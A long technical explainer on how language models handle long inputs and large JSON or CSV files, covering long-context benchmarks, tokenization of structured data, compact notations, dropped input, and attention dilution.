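The researchers also tried blank space on three commercial models of the time, and two of them did much better. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every variable sum right at every length, up to 30,000 spaces. GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval and 1 on MMLU. Gemini improved on GSM8K, from 83.2 percent without filler to 91.8 percent with 15,000 spaces and 89.4 percent with 30,000. There is no good reason to expect spaces to help with arithmetic, so differences of this size may partly reflect chance or the form of the prompt.

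The results for the third model, a version of Claude 3, are harder to use. Its MMLU score fell from 82.2 to 14.6 percent, well below the 25 percent that random guessing would give on questions with four options. Failing to find the evidence should not by itself push the score below chance, so the model may have declined to answer or answered in the wrong format. Its scores on variable sums and programming are identical at all four lengths, which looks like a copying error.

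Du and colleagues did not measure recitation for the commercial models because these sometimes refused to recite evidence from a long input. The claim that performance drops even with perfect retrieval therefore rests on two small models. For the commercial models, the study found modest losses on some tasks and none on others.

### Reciting the evidence first

If length itself hurts performance, shortening the input should help even when the model can already find the evidence it needs. The researchers tested this with a two-step remedy. The model first recites the relevant evidence from the long input. It then receives a new prompt containing only that recited evidence and the question.

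The method raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5 to 66.7 percent when the input contained about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler. It also added 5.6 points without filler, so not all of the gain came from shortening the input, though most of it probably did.

GPT-4o gained less. The researchers tested it on two sets of questions from RULER, a 2024 benchmark in which a model has to pick out the documents that contain the answer. On the harder set, the remedy raised its accuracy from 68.4 to 72.4 percent at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2 to 65.4 percent at 128,000. On the easier set, it added 1.8 points at 4,000 tokens and made no difference at 128,000. If the remedy worked only by undoing the effect of length, the largest gains should have come at the longest inputs. At that length, finding the evidence may have become the harder part of the task, and reciting the wrong documents would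 not help the model answer.

For the file of 2,000 orders, the remedy works best for a lookup. The model would copy out order 1042, about 50 tokens, and answer from that. To add up the refunds, it could copy the 160 refunded orders and work from roughly 8,000 tokens instead of 100,000. But choosing those 160 is the filtering task itself, and the total will omit any order the model fails to copy.

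### Adding text that resembles the answer

In a July 2025 study, Hong and colleagues still required the model to search, but varied the text it had to search through. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers work at Chroma, which makes retrieval software for AI applications and so benefits from evidence that long prompts are a poor substitute for retrieval. They published their code, so others can check the results.

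The main experiments extend the usual needle test. One question was about the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, and the planted answer, or needle, was to write every week. After checking that the surrounding essays contained no other answer, the researchers tested each combination of needle and text at eight lengths and 11 needle positions.

All the models got worse as the text grew, and faster when the needle had less in common with the wording of the question. The stronger models found even the less similar needles in short texts, so those needles were not too obscure to find. The needle's position made no notable difference, unlike the position of a record in the merged JSON objects described earlier.

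The researchers then added distractors, sentences that resemble the answer but are wrong. One gave the best tip from a college professor, and another gave the worst advice from the classmate. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the text got longer. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, whereas GPT models more often gave a wrong answer confidently.

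This matters for structured data because nearly every record in a data file is a distractor for some question about another record. Hong and colleagues kept the number of distractors at one or four as they lengthened an essay collection, but a shop that adds a thousand orders to its file adds a thousand entries with the same fields as the one the user wants. A needle test with unrelated filler therefore probably understates how much a growing data file reduces the performance of models of that generation.

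All 18 models did better, on average, when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays than when they left them in order. The researchers had expected a stray sentence to stand out more in a coherent essay. They don't explain the result, and it is hard to say what it means for JSON, which has a rigid structure but no train of thought.

In another experiment, models answered 306 questions using chat histories that averaged about 113,000 tokens, and again using excerpts of about 300 tokens that contained only the relevant messages. Every model did better with the excerpts. Letting models reason before answering improved the results on both versions but did not close the gap. In one case, when asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the history did not give the dates. The comparison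 doesn't isolate length, because with the full history models must also find the relevant messages, but users with long documents face both difficulties.

The simplest test required no search. The models had to copy a series of 25 to 10,000 words that were all the same, such as "apple", except for one, such as "apples". The researchers scored each copy by the share of it that differed from the original, so a constant error rate per word would have kept scores about level, even though longer copies offer more chances to make a mistake. Scores worsened for all the models as the series grew, and some models began to produce words that were not in the input. The researchers switched reasoning off or set it to the minimum, so current models in normal use may well copy better.

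### What the main benchmarks measure

Developers rarely publish tests as controlled as these. They mostly report scores on a few standard benchmarks, which differ in what the model has to do and in what grows along with the input:

| Benchmark | The model's task | What grows with the input |
|---|---|---|
| Single needle | Report one planted fact | Unrelated text |
| RULER | Several tasks, including finding answers in a set of documents and tracing the values of variables | Mostly material that is irrelevant to the answer |
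| MRCR | Return the reply to one of several similar requests in a conversation | The rest of the conversation |
| GraphWalks | Follow links between items in a large network | The network that the model has to search |
| OOLONG | Judge many pieces of text and combine the judgments, for instance into a count | The number of judgments |

The single-needle test is the easiest, because the question usually shares words with the answer and nothing else in the text resembles the answer. Models have had near-perfect scores on this test for years.

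In MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), a conversation contains several similar requests, and the model has to return the reply to a particular one, such as the third. The eight-needle version has eight such requests. The model can't stop at the first match because it has to work out which request came third. A comparable question about the shop would be which order was a certain customer's third refund. The number of similar requests stays at eight as the conversation grows, so MRCR comes closer than GraphWalks to isolating the effect of length.

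In GraphWalks, the input is a list of one-way links between items with random names. For the "parents" task, the model has to name every item that links directly to a given one. For the "breadth-first search" task, it has to find every item a certain number of steps from a starting item. A database has the same structure when orders point to customers and customers point to regions. As Hong and colleagues point out, a longer GraphWalks input contains a larger network, so a lower score at a million tokens could come from the length, the added searching or both.

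GraphWalks answers are lists, and the benchmark scores them with a measure called F1. It combines precision (*P*), the share of the listed items that belong there, with recall (*R*), the share of the correct items that the model listed:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A list with 37 of the shop's 40 large refunds and no wrong entries has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.925, which gives an F1 of 0.96. A model can therefore have a high F1 even when many of its lists are slightly wrong.

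### Current scores

OpenAI reports that on eight-needle MRCR, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5 percent on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8 percent on inputs of 512,000 to a million, while the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent and 96.3 percent. In the longer range, Astra's shortfall from a perfect score was about one-seventh of Sol's. Doubling the input length lowered Astra's score by less than 4 points, compared with almost 18 for Sol.

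These results are much better than any in the older studies, so it is unsafe to apply the older figures to current models. For example, GPT-4o had an effective length of 7,000 characters on one of the key-value tasks described earlier, but that figure would not help a user predict how GPT-6 Astra handles the same file.

The scores come from OpenAI's own runs and are the model's highest across all levels of reasoning effort. Willison, who blogs about language models, wrote that OpenAI may have overcome a persistent difficulty, but he relied on the company's figures. The same post shows how much the software around a model can affect its score. On a different benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's software and 62.7 percent with the benchmark's default version. OpenAI's table has no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini models, so it can't be used to compare companies.

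Anthropic has used GraphWalks. In June 2026, Anthropic published these F1 scores, in percent, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a document about the model's abilities and safety:

| Model | Breadth-first, 256,000 tokens | Breadth-first, 1 million | Parents, 256,000 tokens | Parents, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 99.96 | 97.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.7 | 74.3 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
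| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 99.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 | 90.1 | 58.5 |

At 256,000 tokens, Claude Mythos 5 was almost perfect at finding parents. It missed one item in each of four runs, always in the same problem, and none in the fifth. At a million tokens, it scored 18 points lower on the breadth-first search than on the parents task. The inputs for the two tasks are equally long, so length alone can't explain the gap. Following links over several steps is harder because missing an item early also means missing the items reached through it.

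The comparison with GPT-5.5 is less certain because Anthropic took that model's scores from OpenAI but changed the test for its own models. It reworded an ambiguous instruction and gave full credit for an empty list when the correct list was empty. Outsiders also can't repeat the million-token test through Anthropic's public service, because the problems exceed the service's limit.

There are fewer long-context results to compare for more recent Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, lists only ProgramBench under the heading of long context, without GraphWalks or MRCR. In ProgramBench, an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled form and its documentation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, has the same single test, on which Fable 5.1 scored 87.6 percent and Opus 5 scored 85.4 percent. The benchmark table in Anthropic's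 *Claude Fable 5.2* contains no long-context retrieval test.

Anthropic uses ProgramBench because the agent's work can take up as much as the full million-token window and resembles what customers do. That is a fair argument for programmers, but the test is less informative than GraphWalks for someone with a large table, because the agent decides what to open and the score mixes reading with planning, programming and testing. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 have come out since these retrieval scores, and either may do better.

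### From finding records to filtering and adding them

The file of 2,000 orders is about 100,000 tokens long, far shorter than the inputs on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent. A model that can pick out the third of eight similar requests from half a million tokens should have little trouble finding the status of order 1042. For lookups in files of this size, length is probably no longer a serious obstacle for the best models.

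The parents task is also some evidence that models can filter long inputs. The model has to return every match, and Claude Mythos 5 did so almost without error in inputs more than twice as long as the file of orders. But the question includes the exact name to look for. That makes the task similar to finding every order from customer 88213, but not to finding every refund above 500 dollars, where there is no single string to match.

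Average scores also don't show how often a complete list is right. On DeepSearchQA, a web research test that calls for exhaustive lists, Anthropic reports an F1 of 94.2 percent for Claude Mythos 5, but only 87 percent of its answers were fully correct. The test involves searching the web, so its error rate doesn't carry over to a JSON file. The gap between the two measures would still matter to a shop that wants all 40 large refunds.

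These scores are weakest as evidence that a model can aggregate. Neither MRCR nor GraphWalks requires the model to add anything up, and an MRCR answer comes from one place in the input. An OOLONG answer depends on many separate judgments, as the total of all refunds does. A high OOLONG score would be better evidence that a model can handle a sales report than a perfect MRCR score.

GDP.pdf, a benchmark from Surge AI, has 100 requests that involve dense professional documents, such as dosage tables that run over several pages and quarterly reports whose figures have to agree. It is a rougher check on the effect of length because some failures may come from reading the PDF pages as images or from missing expert knowledge. In Surge's test, Claude Fable 5 met every condition of a request 29.8 percent of the time without tools. In Anthropic's own runs, Claude Mythos 5 met 72.7 percent of the individual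 conditions without tools and 87.6 percent when it could use Python and crop images.

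## How JSON is turned into tokens, and what is lost before the model reads it

The file of 2,000 orders can take about 42,000 tokens or more than 140,000, depending only on its layout. Many of the models described so far did worse on longer inputs, so layout may affect the answers as well as the cost. A tokenizer also splits numbers and punctuation in places that have little to do with where fields and records begin, and the model receives the resulting fragments.

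### From characters to tokens

A common way to build a tokenizer is byte-pair encoding. It starts with the 256 possible bytes, which can represent any text. It then repeatedly finds the pair of neighboring tokens that occurs most often in a large collection of text and adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, until the vocabulary is large enough. Frequent strings become single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces. PyPI's *tiktoken 0.9.0*, the download page for OpenAI's tokenizer software, gives the example of "encoding", which is often split into "encod" and "ing". A model is trained on many words containing "ing" and can apply what it learned from them.

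OpenAI's o200k_base, the tokenizer for GPT-4o and the first GPT-5 models, has 199,998 ordinary tokens. Before it merges anything, it cuts the text into pieces by a fixed rule, and no token can extend across a cut. docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.5.1*, the source code of a program that reproduces several tokenizers, contains this rule. A piece is usually a word (sometimes with the space or punctuation mark before it), a group of one to three digits, or a run of punctuation. The sample order begins with these 13 pieces, where ␣ stands for a space:

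```
{"   id   ":   ␣   104   2   ,   ␣"   status   ":   ␣"   refunded   ",
```

The whole order comes to 49 pieces. An unusual word can need several tokens, so 49 is a minimum. The same rule gives these counts for other layouts of the same order:

| Layout | Field names | Values | Punctuation | Spaces and line breaks alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON, indented over several lines | 8 | 11 | 32 | 19 | 70 |
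| JSON on one line, with spaces | 8 | 11 | 26 | 4 | 49 |
| Compact JSON, without spaces | 8 | 11 | 16 | 0 | 35 |
| CSV, in two tables | 0 | 15 | 3 | 3 | 21 |

Compact JSON saves more tokens than the spaces alone took up, because the tokenizer can keep longer runs of punctuation together, such as the `},{"` between two items. CSV (comma-separated values) lists the field names once, at the top, followed by one row per record. A CSV row can't contain a list of further records, so the shop would need one table for orders and another for items, with the order's number repeated in each item's row. All 2,000 orders take at least 140,000 tokens as indented JSON, 98,000 as JSON on one line, 70,000 as compact JSON and 42,000 as CSV.

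Deeper indentation adds few tokens, because the rule keeps a run of spaces together. Yesilyurt (2026) found in *Reverse-Engineering the OpenAI's GPT-5 Tokenizer* that runs of four and eight spaces are single tokens in o200k_base. The number of tokens used for indentation therefore depends mostly on the number of lines.

Actual token counts show a similar gap. *JTON* (Nandakishore, 2026) reports that 1,000 employee records with four fields each took 33,403 tokens as indented JSON and 17,403 as compact JSON with the o200k_base tokenizer. Twenty Twitter messages took 4,166 tokens as indented JSON, 3,673 as compact JSON, 1,916 as YAML, 1,430 as a Markdown table and 1,303 as CSV. *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) recommends YAML over JSON because of tokenization, but whether YAML uses fewer tokens depends on the data and on whether the JSON is indented or compact. For 20 GitHub events, YAML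 took 1,185 tokens, fewer than indented JSON (1,388) but more than compact JSON (968).

Long field names increase the token count further. *ONTO* (Deekeswar, 2026) counted 79,774 tokens for 1,000 sensor readings in JSON, using an older OpenAI tokenizer, and attributed 42,000 of them to field names and only 14,274 to values. The figure for values must be too low, because it allows about 14 tokens for the eight values in each record, and five of the values in the study's own example, including "sensor-001" and "-122.41", need at least 16. The total doesn't depend on this breakdown, and repeated field names are still a large part of it.

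### Identifiers and numbers in fragments

The tokenizer splits the order number 1042 into "104" and "2". Ten orders in the file have identifiers that start with "104", and 200 have identifiers that end with "2" as a separate token. Both tokens can also appear in prices and quantities. The model needs both tokens, in the identifier field, to find the right order, so if it relies too much on the first, it could easily confuse orders 1042 and 1043.

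Random identifiers break into more tokens. The rule separates letters from digits, so `3f2a9c81`, a string like those at the start of many database keys, becomes at least seven tokens. The model has to match all of them, and none means anything by itself.

Even an ordinary word can have different tokens in the question and in the data. In "Which orders were refunded?", the token is "refunded" with a space in front. In the JSON it is the word alone, and in the CSV it includes the comma before the word. Models see such variants often enough to learn that they are equivalent. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related difficulty when models copy text. A word that was one token in the input may become two tokens in the output, and the token that contains a JSON value's opening quotation mark may also contain the beginning of the value.

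Tokenizers differ in how they group digits. The Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 tokenizers, like o200k_base, put up to three digits in a token. Qwen2's tokenizer puts each digit in its own token, according to docs.rs, so 1042 becomes four tokens. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) lists Llama 2, Gemma and Phi-3 among the other models with single-digit tokens.

Grouping digits in threes from the left makes numbers harder to compare. A refund of 1204 dollars becomes "120" and "4". The model has no access to the "4" while it processes "120", so it can't recognize that the amount is above 500 dollars until it reaches the second token. The value of a group also depends on how many digits follow it, so "104" stands for 104 tens in 1042 and 104 thousands in 104299. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites 2024 work by Singh and Strouse,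 who found that arithmetic is less accurate when digits are grouped in threes from the left than when they are grouped from the right or kept single.

A thousands comma forces the better grouping, because "1,042" splits into "1", a comma and "042". *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) reports that some models did as well or better with correctly placed commas, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently worse with formatted numbers. But JSON doesn't allow commas inside numbers, so the shop would have to store its totals as text, which would make them harder for programs to use.

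Digit grouping probably explains little of models' trouble with filtering. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), almost all the models sorted numbers and found minimums and maximums without error. They did very well at addition but, without extended reasoning, badly at multiplication and division. A model that can reliably tell that 618.50 is more than 500 may still overlook the order that contains it, or match the amount to the wrong status.

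### Brackets and rows without labels

The sample order ends with `}]}`. The first brace closes the bulb, the square bracket closes the list of items, and the last brace closes the order. The splitting rule keeps all three in one piece that doesn't identify what they close, so the model has to infer this from the brackets that came before. Deekeswar argues that deep nesting makes these dependencies long. The XML format closes an order with a tag that repeats the word "order", but this uses more tokens. Indentation partly replaces these labels, since the number of spaces before a brace shows its depth, so removing it saves tokens but also removes a cue.

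Tokenizers often combine several symbols into one token in text of this kind. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) reports that punctuation in program code fell inside longer tokens at least 50 percent of the time for every tokenizer and programming language tested, except with Gemma's tokenizer, where the rate was 17 percent.

A JSON record repeats "qty" just before each quantity, but CSV rows don't label their values. In the CSV table of orders, the column names appear only at the top, about 16,000 tokens above the last row. The rows also aren't numbered unless someone adds row numbers, which is partly why models did so badly when researchers asked for a cell by its row and column.

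Some old evidence suggests that bare separators make tables harder for models to read. Microsoft's *Improving LLM understanding of structured data and exploring advanced prompting methods* reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did 6.76 percent worse with CSV and similar formats than with HTML. HTML marks the edges of every cell but doesn't repeat the column names, so missing names can't explain the difference. But DeepSeek-R1 did far worse with HTML than with Markdown when it had to locate cells, which suggests that the best notation depends on the model and the task.

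### Do compact notations help?

Several developers have designed notations that keep JSON's nesting but drop most of the repetition. TOON (Token-Oriented Object Notation) uses indentation in place of braces and puts similar records in rows under a single heading. TRON (Token Reduced Object Notation) defines the structure of a repeated object once and then writes each object in a short form. Nandakishore's JTON (JSON Tabular Object Notation) adds a table, called a Zen Grid, to ordinary JSON. The items in the sample order would look like this:

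```
[2: name, qty; "desk lamp", 1; "bulb", 4]
```

*Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) tested TOON and TRON with five configurations of open-weight models on four tool-use benchmarks. In one condition, the models read tool descriptions and results in the new notation but still wrote their requests in JSON. TRON saved up to 27 percent of the tokens, and its effect on a model's average accuracy ranged from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 14. TOON saved 2 to 18 percent and lowered average accuracy by up to 9 points. TRON's largest token saving and largest accuracy loss both came from Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched off.

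Individual results varied much more than the averages. With TOON, Mistral-Small-24B's score fell from 89 to 53 percent on one group of tasks but rose 13 points on another benchmark, where it used 29 percent fewer tokens. TRON increased the token count by up to 21 percent on tasks with only a few tools, because defining the shared structures took more tokens than it saved.

Results were worse when the models also had to write in the new notation. On tasks that called for several tool requests at once, accuracy fell almost to zero for most combinations of model and notation. On tasks with many steps, the model went through another round of reasoning when the software couldn't read a request, and some configurations used 8 to 11 percent more tokens than with JSON.

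McMillan (2026), in *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, reached a milder conclusion after 9,649 trials with 11 models. In the main experiment of 8,401 trials, the models read a description of database tables in YAML, Markdown, JSON or TOON, then wrote queries. When they looked up the description in files, accuracy was 75.4 percent with YAML, 74.9 with Markdown, and 72.3 with both JSON and TOON. If the format had no effect, differences at least this large would arise by chance almost half the time (*p* = 0.484).

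That doesn't prove that format has no effect, and the gap between the best and worst formats varied by model. It was 1.8 to 5.4 points for the three strongest models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 20 points for Llama 4 Maverick. Kutschka and Geiger tested only mid-sized open models, so both studies are consistent with the idea that notation affects stronger models less.

Neither study bears directly on the shop's question. McMillan gave the models the names of tables and columns but none of the records, and Kutschka and Geiger scored tool use. McMillan's version of TOON also has keywords such as TABLE and COL, which don't appear in Kutschka and Geiger's description of the notation, so the two studies may not have tested exactly the same notation.

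Nandakishore did test data, asking ten models questions about seven tables of 20 to 25 rows, with each table given once in compact JSON and once as Zen Grids. The reported token saving is 15 to 60 percent, although one comparison lists the GitHub events at 968 tokens in both notations, which would mean no saving. Overall accuracy was 59.1 percent with JSON and 59.4 percent with Zen Grids, which Nandakishore calls a small net win.

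The difference is one more correct answer out of 350. That is reasonable evidence that the notation does no great harm on small tables, but not that it helps. GPT-5.1 got three fewer of its 35 questions right with Zen Grids. With both notations, the models answered 96 percent of the lookups correctly but only about half of the filtering questions. So the models filtered poorly even in tables of 25 rows, and a shorter notation didn't fix that.

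Removing the indentation from a JSON file saves more tokens than then switching to a new notation. On Nandakishore's 1,000 employee records, removing it saved 16,000 tokens, and switching from compact JSON to a Zen Grid saved another 4,000. For flat tables, CSV is smaller still. According to the TOON project's own documentation, reproduced by Socket, TOON uses 5 to 10 percent more tokens than CSV on purely tabular data but is more reliable because it includes the length of each list and its fields.

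### Why a familiar notation can beat a shorter one

Models see enormous amounts of JSON in training and routinely use it to call tools, so they have learned what usually follows a quotation mark and a colon, and how a list of records continues. They have seen very little TOON or TRON, so they have to work out the notation from the prompt. Kutschka and Geiger found that Qwen3-32B read TOON as well as JSON when it could reason first, but lost 8 points of accuracy when it couldn't. DeepSeek-R1-Distill lost accuracy with TOON even though it is also a reasoning model.

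*Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues, 2026) comes close to separating the effect of a notation's familiarity from that of its length. It describes two small models trained to turn pizza orders into structured data in six notations. A pizza with pepperoni and extra cheese took 33 tokens in JSON, 8 in a symbolic shorthand and 7 in plain words. The shorthand used fewer characters than the plain words but not fewer tokens, because the tokenizer split "+cheese" into three tokens and "extra cheese" into two. The two notations averaged about the same number of tokens, but the plain words gave higher accuracy, by 7.8 points for one model and 5.4 for the other.

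Shortening the labels in a bracketed notation to single letters lowered the first model's accuracy by 10.6 points. Renaming "status" to "s" to save tokens could therefore lower accuracy too. The evidence is indirect, since these models were writing data after special training, and reading a file may depend less on the labels.

An unfamiliar notation has other drawbacks. The prompt has to explain it, and *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (Matveev, 2026) found, according to Kutschka and Geiger's summary, that the explanation can take as many tokens as the notation saves when the output is short. *Are LLMs Ready for TOON?* (Masciari, Orlando and colleagues, 2026) reports that models wrote shorter output in TOON but made more structural mistakes, though larger models made fewer.

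In McMillan's experiments, the TOON files were about 25 percent smaller than the YAML files, but the models used 38 percent more tokens to work with them. The models searched the files for text patterns. Each match in a TOON file returned a denser block of text, and some models tried patterns from familiar formats before they found one that worked. In the worst case, Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 16 searches to find what took 3 searches in YAML.

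### Data that the model never receives

Sometimes a model gets an order wrong because the application never passed that order on. An application may cut off a large tool output at a fixed length to keep it from filling the whole window. With a limit of 25,000 tokens, the model would receive about 500 of the 2,000 orders in one-line JSON, or 700 in compact JSON. Even if it added up the refunds in the first 500 orders correctly, its total would be about a quarter of the true one. In CSV, with the table of orders first, the model would receive all 2,000 orders, but the items for only about 700 of them.

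The service that supplies the data can have the same effect. Many services return long lists in pages of, say, 100 records, with a field indicating that more follow. Each page is complete, valid JSON, so nothing looks wrong, but a model that doesn't request the next page will answer from only the first 100 records.

When a user uploads a file instead of pasting its text into a message, the application may divide the file into excerpts, search them for material related to the question, and give the model only the best matches. This works well for looking up the status of order 1042, but it can't work for totaling all 160 refunds, because an excerpt of ten consecutive orders contains fewer than one refund on average, and twenty such excerpts won't contain them all.

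Cutting data into excerpts can also separate values from the information needed to interpret them. A cut through the middle of an order may separate an item from the order's identifier. An excerpt from the middle of a CSV file has no column names, so the model has to guess what each number means. JSON repeats the field names in each record, so they remain in the excerpt, which is a good reason to accept some of the repetition.

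Data can also be lost in the output, when the user asks the model to correct one order and return the whole file. Whether the file fits within the output limit depends on its layout. Indented JSON takes 140,000 tokens or more, which exceeds the 128,000 that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra can write in one reply. Compact JSON would fit within their limit but not Gemini 3.7 Flash's, and CSV would fit within all three. Other tokenizers will give somewhat different totals.

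*TruncProof* (2026) found that models under a token limit often failed to produce valid JSON, mainly because they spent tokens on white space. Asking for compact output didn't reliably keep them within the limit. The paper's method, also called TruncProof, controls the choice of tokens so that the brackets always close in time, and all of its outputs were valid. But no such method can fit 140,000 tokens of orders into 128,000. A valid object with missing orders is arguably more dangerous than a broken one, because a program will reject the broken one. A shortened CSV file has the same problem, because it still looks complete.

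### How to tell lost data from a reading error

The most direct way to check for lost input is to count tokens. A tokenizer program can estimate the file's size before the user sends it, and OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) recommends this for finding out whether a text is too long. Developers who call a model through its API usually get back the number of input tokens it received. If the file should take 98,000 tokens and the API reports 25,000, the application has dropped most of the orders. The API also usually reports whether the model finished its output or reached the output limit.

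Chat applications often show neither figure, but the pattern of omissions can suggest the cause. If the list includes every large refund up to order 1742 and none after it, something probably cut the file off there. If the missing refunds are scattered among others that the model found, a reading error is more likely, unless the application gave the model only excerpts of the file.

The user can also ask for the total of one of the missing orders. If the model gives the exact amount, it had that order when it answered the second question, because a model can hardly guess a figure like 618.50. If the whole file is in the window, the model also had the order for the first question and failed to use it. With an upload, the application may have searched again and fetched an excerpt that it left out the first time. In that case, the user can paste about 50 orders, including a missing one, into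 a message and repeat the original question. If the model still omits the order, it has made a reading error. If it now includes the order, the cause was either the application's handling of the file or the length of the full input, and the token count is the best way to tell which.

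## How attention is divided among thousands of similar records

Suppose the model receives all 2,000 orders but still reports the wrong status for order 1042. The tokens it needed were in the window, so the error came from how the model gathered information from them. Because attention weights add up to 1, any weight given to other orders leaves less for order 1042.

### The attention formula

A transformer layer contains several attention heads, which run the same calculation side by side with different learned numbers. For the token that the model is processing, a head computes a query vector, *q*. For every token it can draw on, it computes a key vector, *kᵢ*, and a value vector, *vᵢ*, where *i* is that token's place in the input. Three steps follow:

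```
score:   sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √m
weight:  wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))
output:  u  = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ
```

The dot product *q* · *kᵢ* multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results, so it is large when the vectors point in similar directions. Each vector has *m* entries, and dividing by √*m* keeps the scores from growing with *m*. The head can draw on *n* tokens, and exp(*s*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *s*.

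The second step, softmax, produces the attention weights. The model then adds each head's output *u* to the current token's vector. When a user asks about order 1042, a head may give that order's tokens high scores because their keys match the query. Their values then carry the status "refunded" to the end of the input, where the model writes its answer.

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between tokens' scores. A token that scores 1 point higher than another gets 2.7 times its weight, and one that scores 10 points higher gets about 22,000 times its weight. But softmax never gives any token a weight of exactly zero, so every comma and bracket in the file receives some weight.

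### What a lead is worth in a longer input

Imagine a token that scores 10 points above all the others, which have equal scores. It counts for *e*¹⁰, or 22,026, against 1 for each of the others. Among 1,000 others, its weight is 22,026 divided by 23,026, or 0.96. Among a million others, the same token with the same score gets only 0.02. This is attention dilution, and the table shows how strongly it depends on the lead:

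| Lead over all other tokens | Weight among 1,000 others | Among 100,000 | Among 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.13 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 10 points | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 15 points | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.77 |

To keep half the attention weight, a token's score must exceed the others' by the natural logarithm of their number, which is 6.9 points for 1,000 other tokens and 13.8 for a million. Every tenfold increase in length adds 2.3 points to the required lead. A model that can produce larger leads can easily meet this requirement, but in a model that can't, the token's share of the weight falls sharply as the input grows.

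If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most *d*, the formula implies that no weight can exceed *eᵈ*/*n*. If the lowest score is *L*, the numerator is at most exp(*L* + *d*), and the denominator has *n* terms of at least exp(*L*) each. The ratio is therefore at most exp(*L* + *d*)/(*n* exp(*L*)), which equals *eᵈ*/*n*.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves that this limit eventually affects every full-attention head. A trained model has a finite vocabulary, and its layers can stretch vectors only by a bounded amount, so *d* has a maximum that doesn't rise with the length of the input. For any positive threshold, however small, all the weights in the head fall below it once the input is long enough.

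The theorem leaves open how long the input has to be. To find out how large *d*, the spread between the highest and lowest scores, is in practice, the researchers ran two of Google's small Gemma models on a program of about 4,000 tokens. The spread averaged 5.7 points in one model and 5.8 in the other. With a spread of 5.7, no token among 100,000 could have a weight above 0.003. But the widest spread in the smaller model was 14.8 points, and at that spread the limit stays above 1 until the input passes 2.6 million tokens, so it rules out nothing at the lengths that models accept today. A few sharp heads may be enough to look something up, so the theorem is compatible with excellent retrieval from a million tokens.

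Veličković and colleagues also trained a tiny model with a single attention head to report a property of the largest item in a set. It trained on sets of up to 16 items and was right 98.6 percent of the time on sets of 16. Its accuracy fell to 81.3 percent with 256 items, 35.7 percent with 2,048 (about as many as the shop has orders) and 12.4 percent with 16,384. Larger sets also contain more items nearly as large as the largest, so the number of items alone doesn't explain the decline.

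### Similar records do more harm than filler

The table shows the right token's lead over tokens that all score equally low, as unrelated text might. In a data file, many tokens match nearly as well as the right one. If the identifier of order 1042 scores only 2 points higher than each of the other 1,999 identifiers, its weight is *e*² / (*e*² + 1,999), or about 0.004.

The rest of the file takes little attention by comparison. Suppose the right identifier scores 10 points higher than each of the other 98,000 tokens in the file, which are braces, field names and item names. The 1,999 rival identifiers then take 98 percent of the weight, although they make up only 2 percent of the tokens, and the other 98,000 tokens take 1.6 percent. Deleting those 98,000 tokens would raise the weight of the right identifier only from 0.0036 to 0.0037, so switching to a more compact notation would not solve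 this problem for the shop.

The weight on the target order depends on how many other orders score close to it. If it leads by 2 points over only the nine other orders whose identifiers start with "104", and by 10 points over everything else, its weight rises to 0.15. The order with the brass doorstop has no close scores to compete with, because no other order contains one.

These leads are hypothetical, and a small weight in one head doesn't necessarily make the model fail. Other heads can use other clues, and later layers repeat the comparison with vectors that earlier layers have updated. Finding out what happens in a real model requires measuring its internals.

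### Inside a model that searches 10,000 documents

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, July 2026) describes experiments with BlockSearch, a model with 0.6 billion parameters (learned numbers). The model reads a collection of short documents, each labeled with a random four-digit code, and writes the code of the one that answers a question. The researchers trained it on collections of 256 documents and tested it on up to 10,000, or about 950,000 tokens. For each of the 400 questions, the largest collection included 24 wrong documents that resembled the right one.

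| | 500 documents | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch names the right document | 95.8% | 43.8% | 18.8% | 0.2% |
| At least one head in layer 19 ranks it first | 98% | 51% | 33% | 8% |
| Its share of layer 19's attention output | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Embedding search finds it | 95.5% | 52.8% | 38.5% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash names it | 95.0% | 52.0% | 35.0% | 16.2% |

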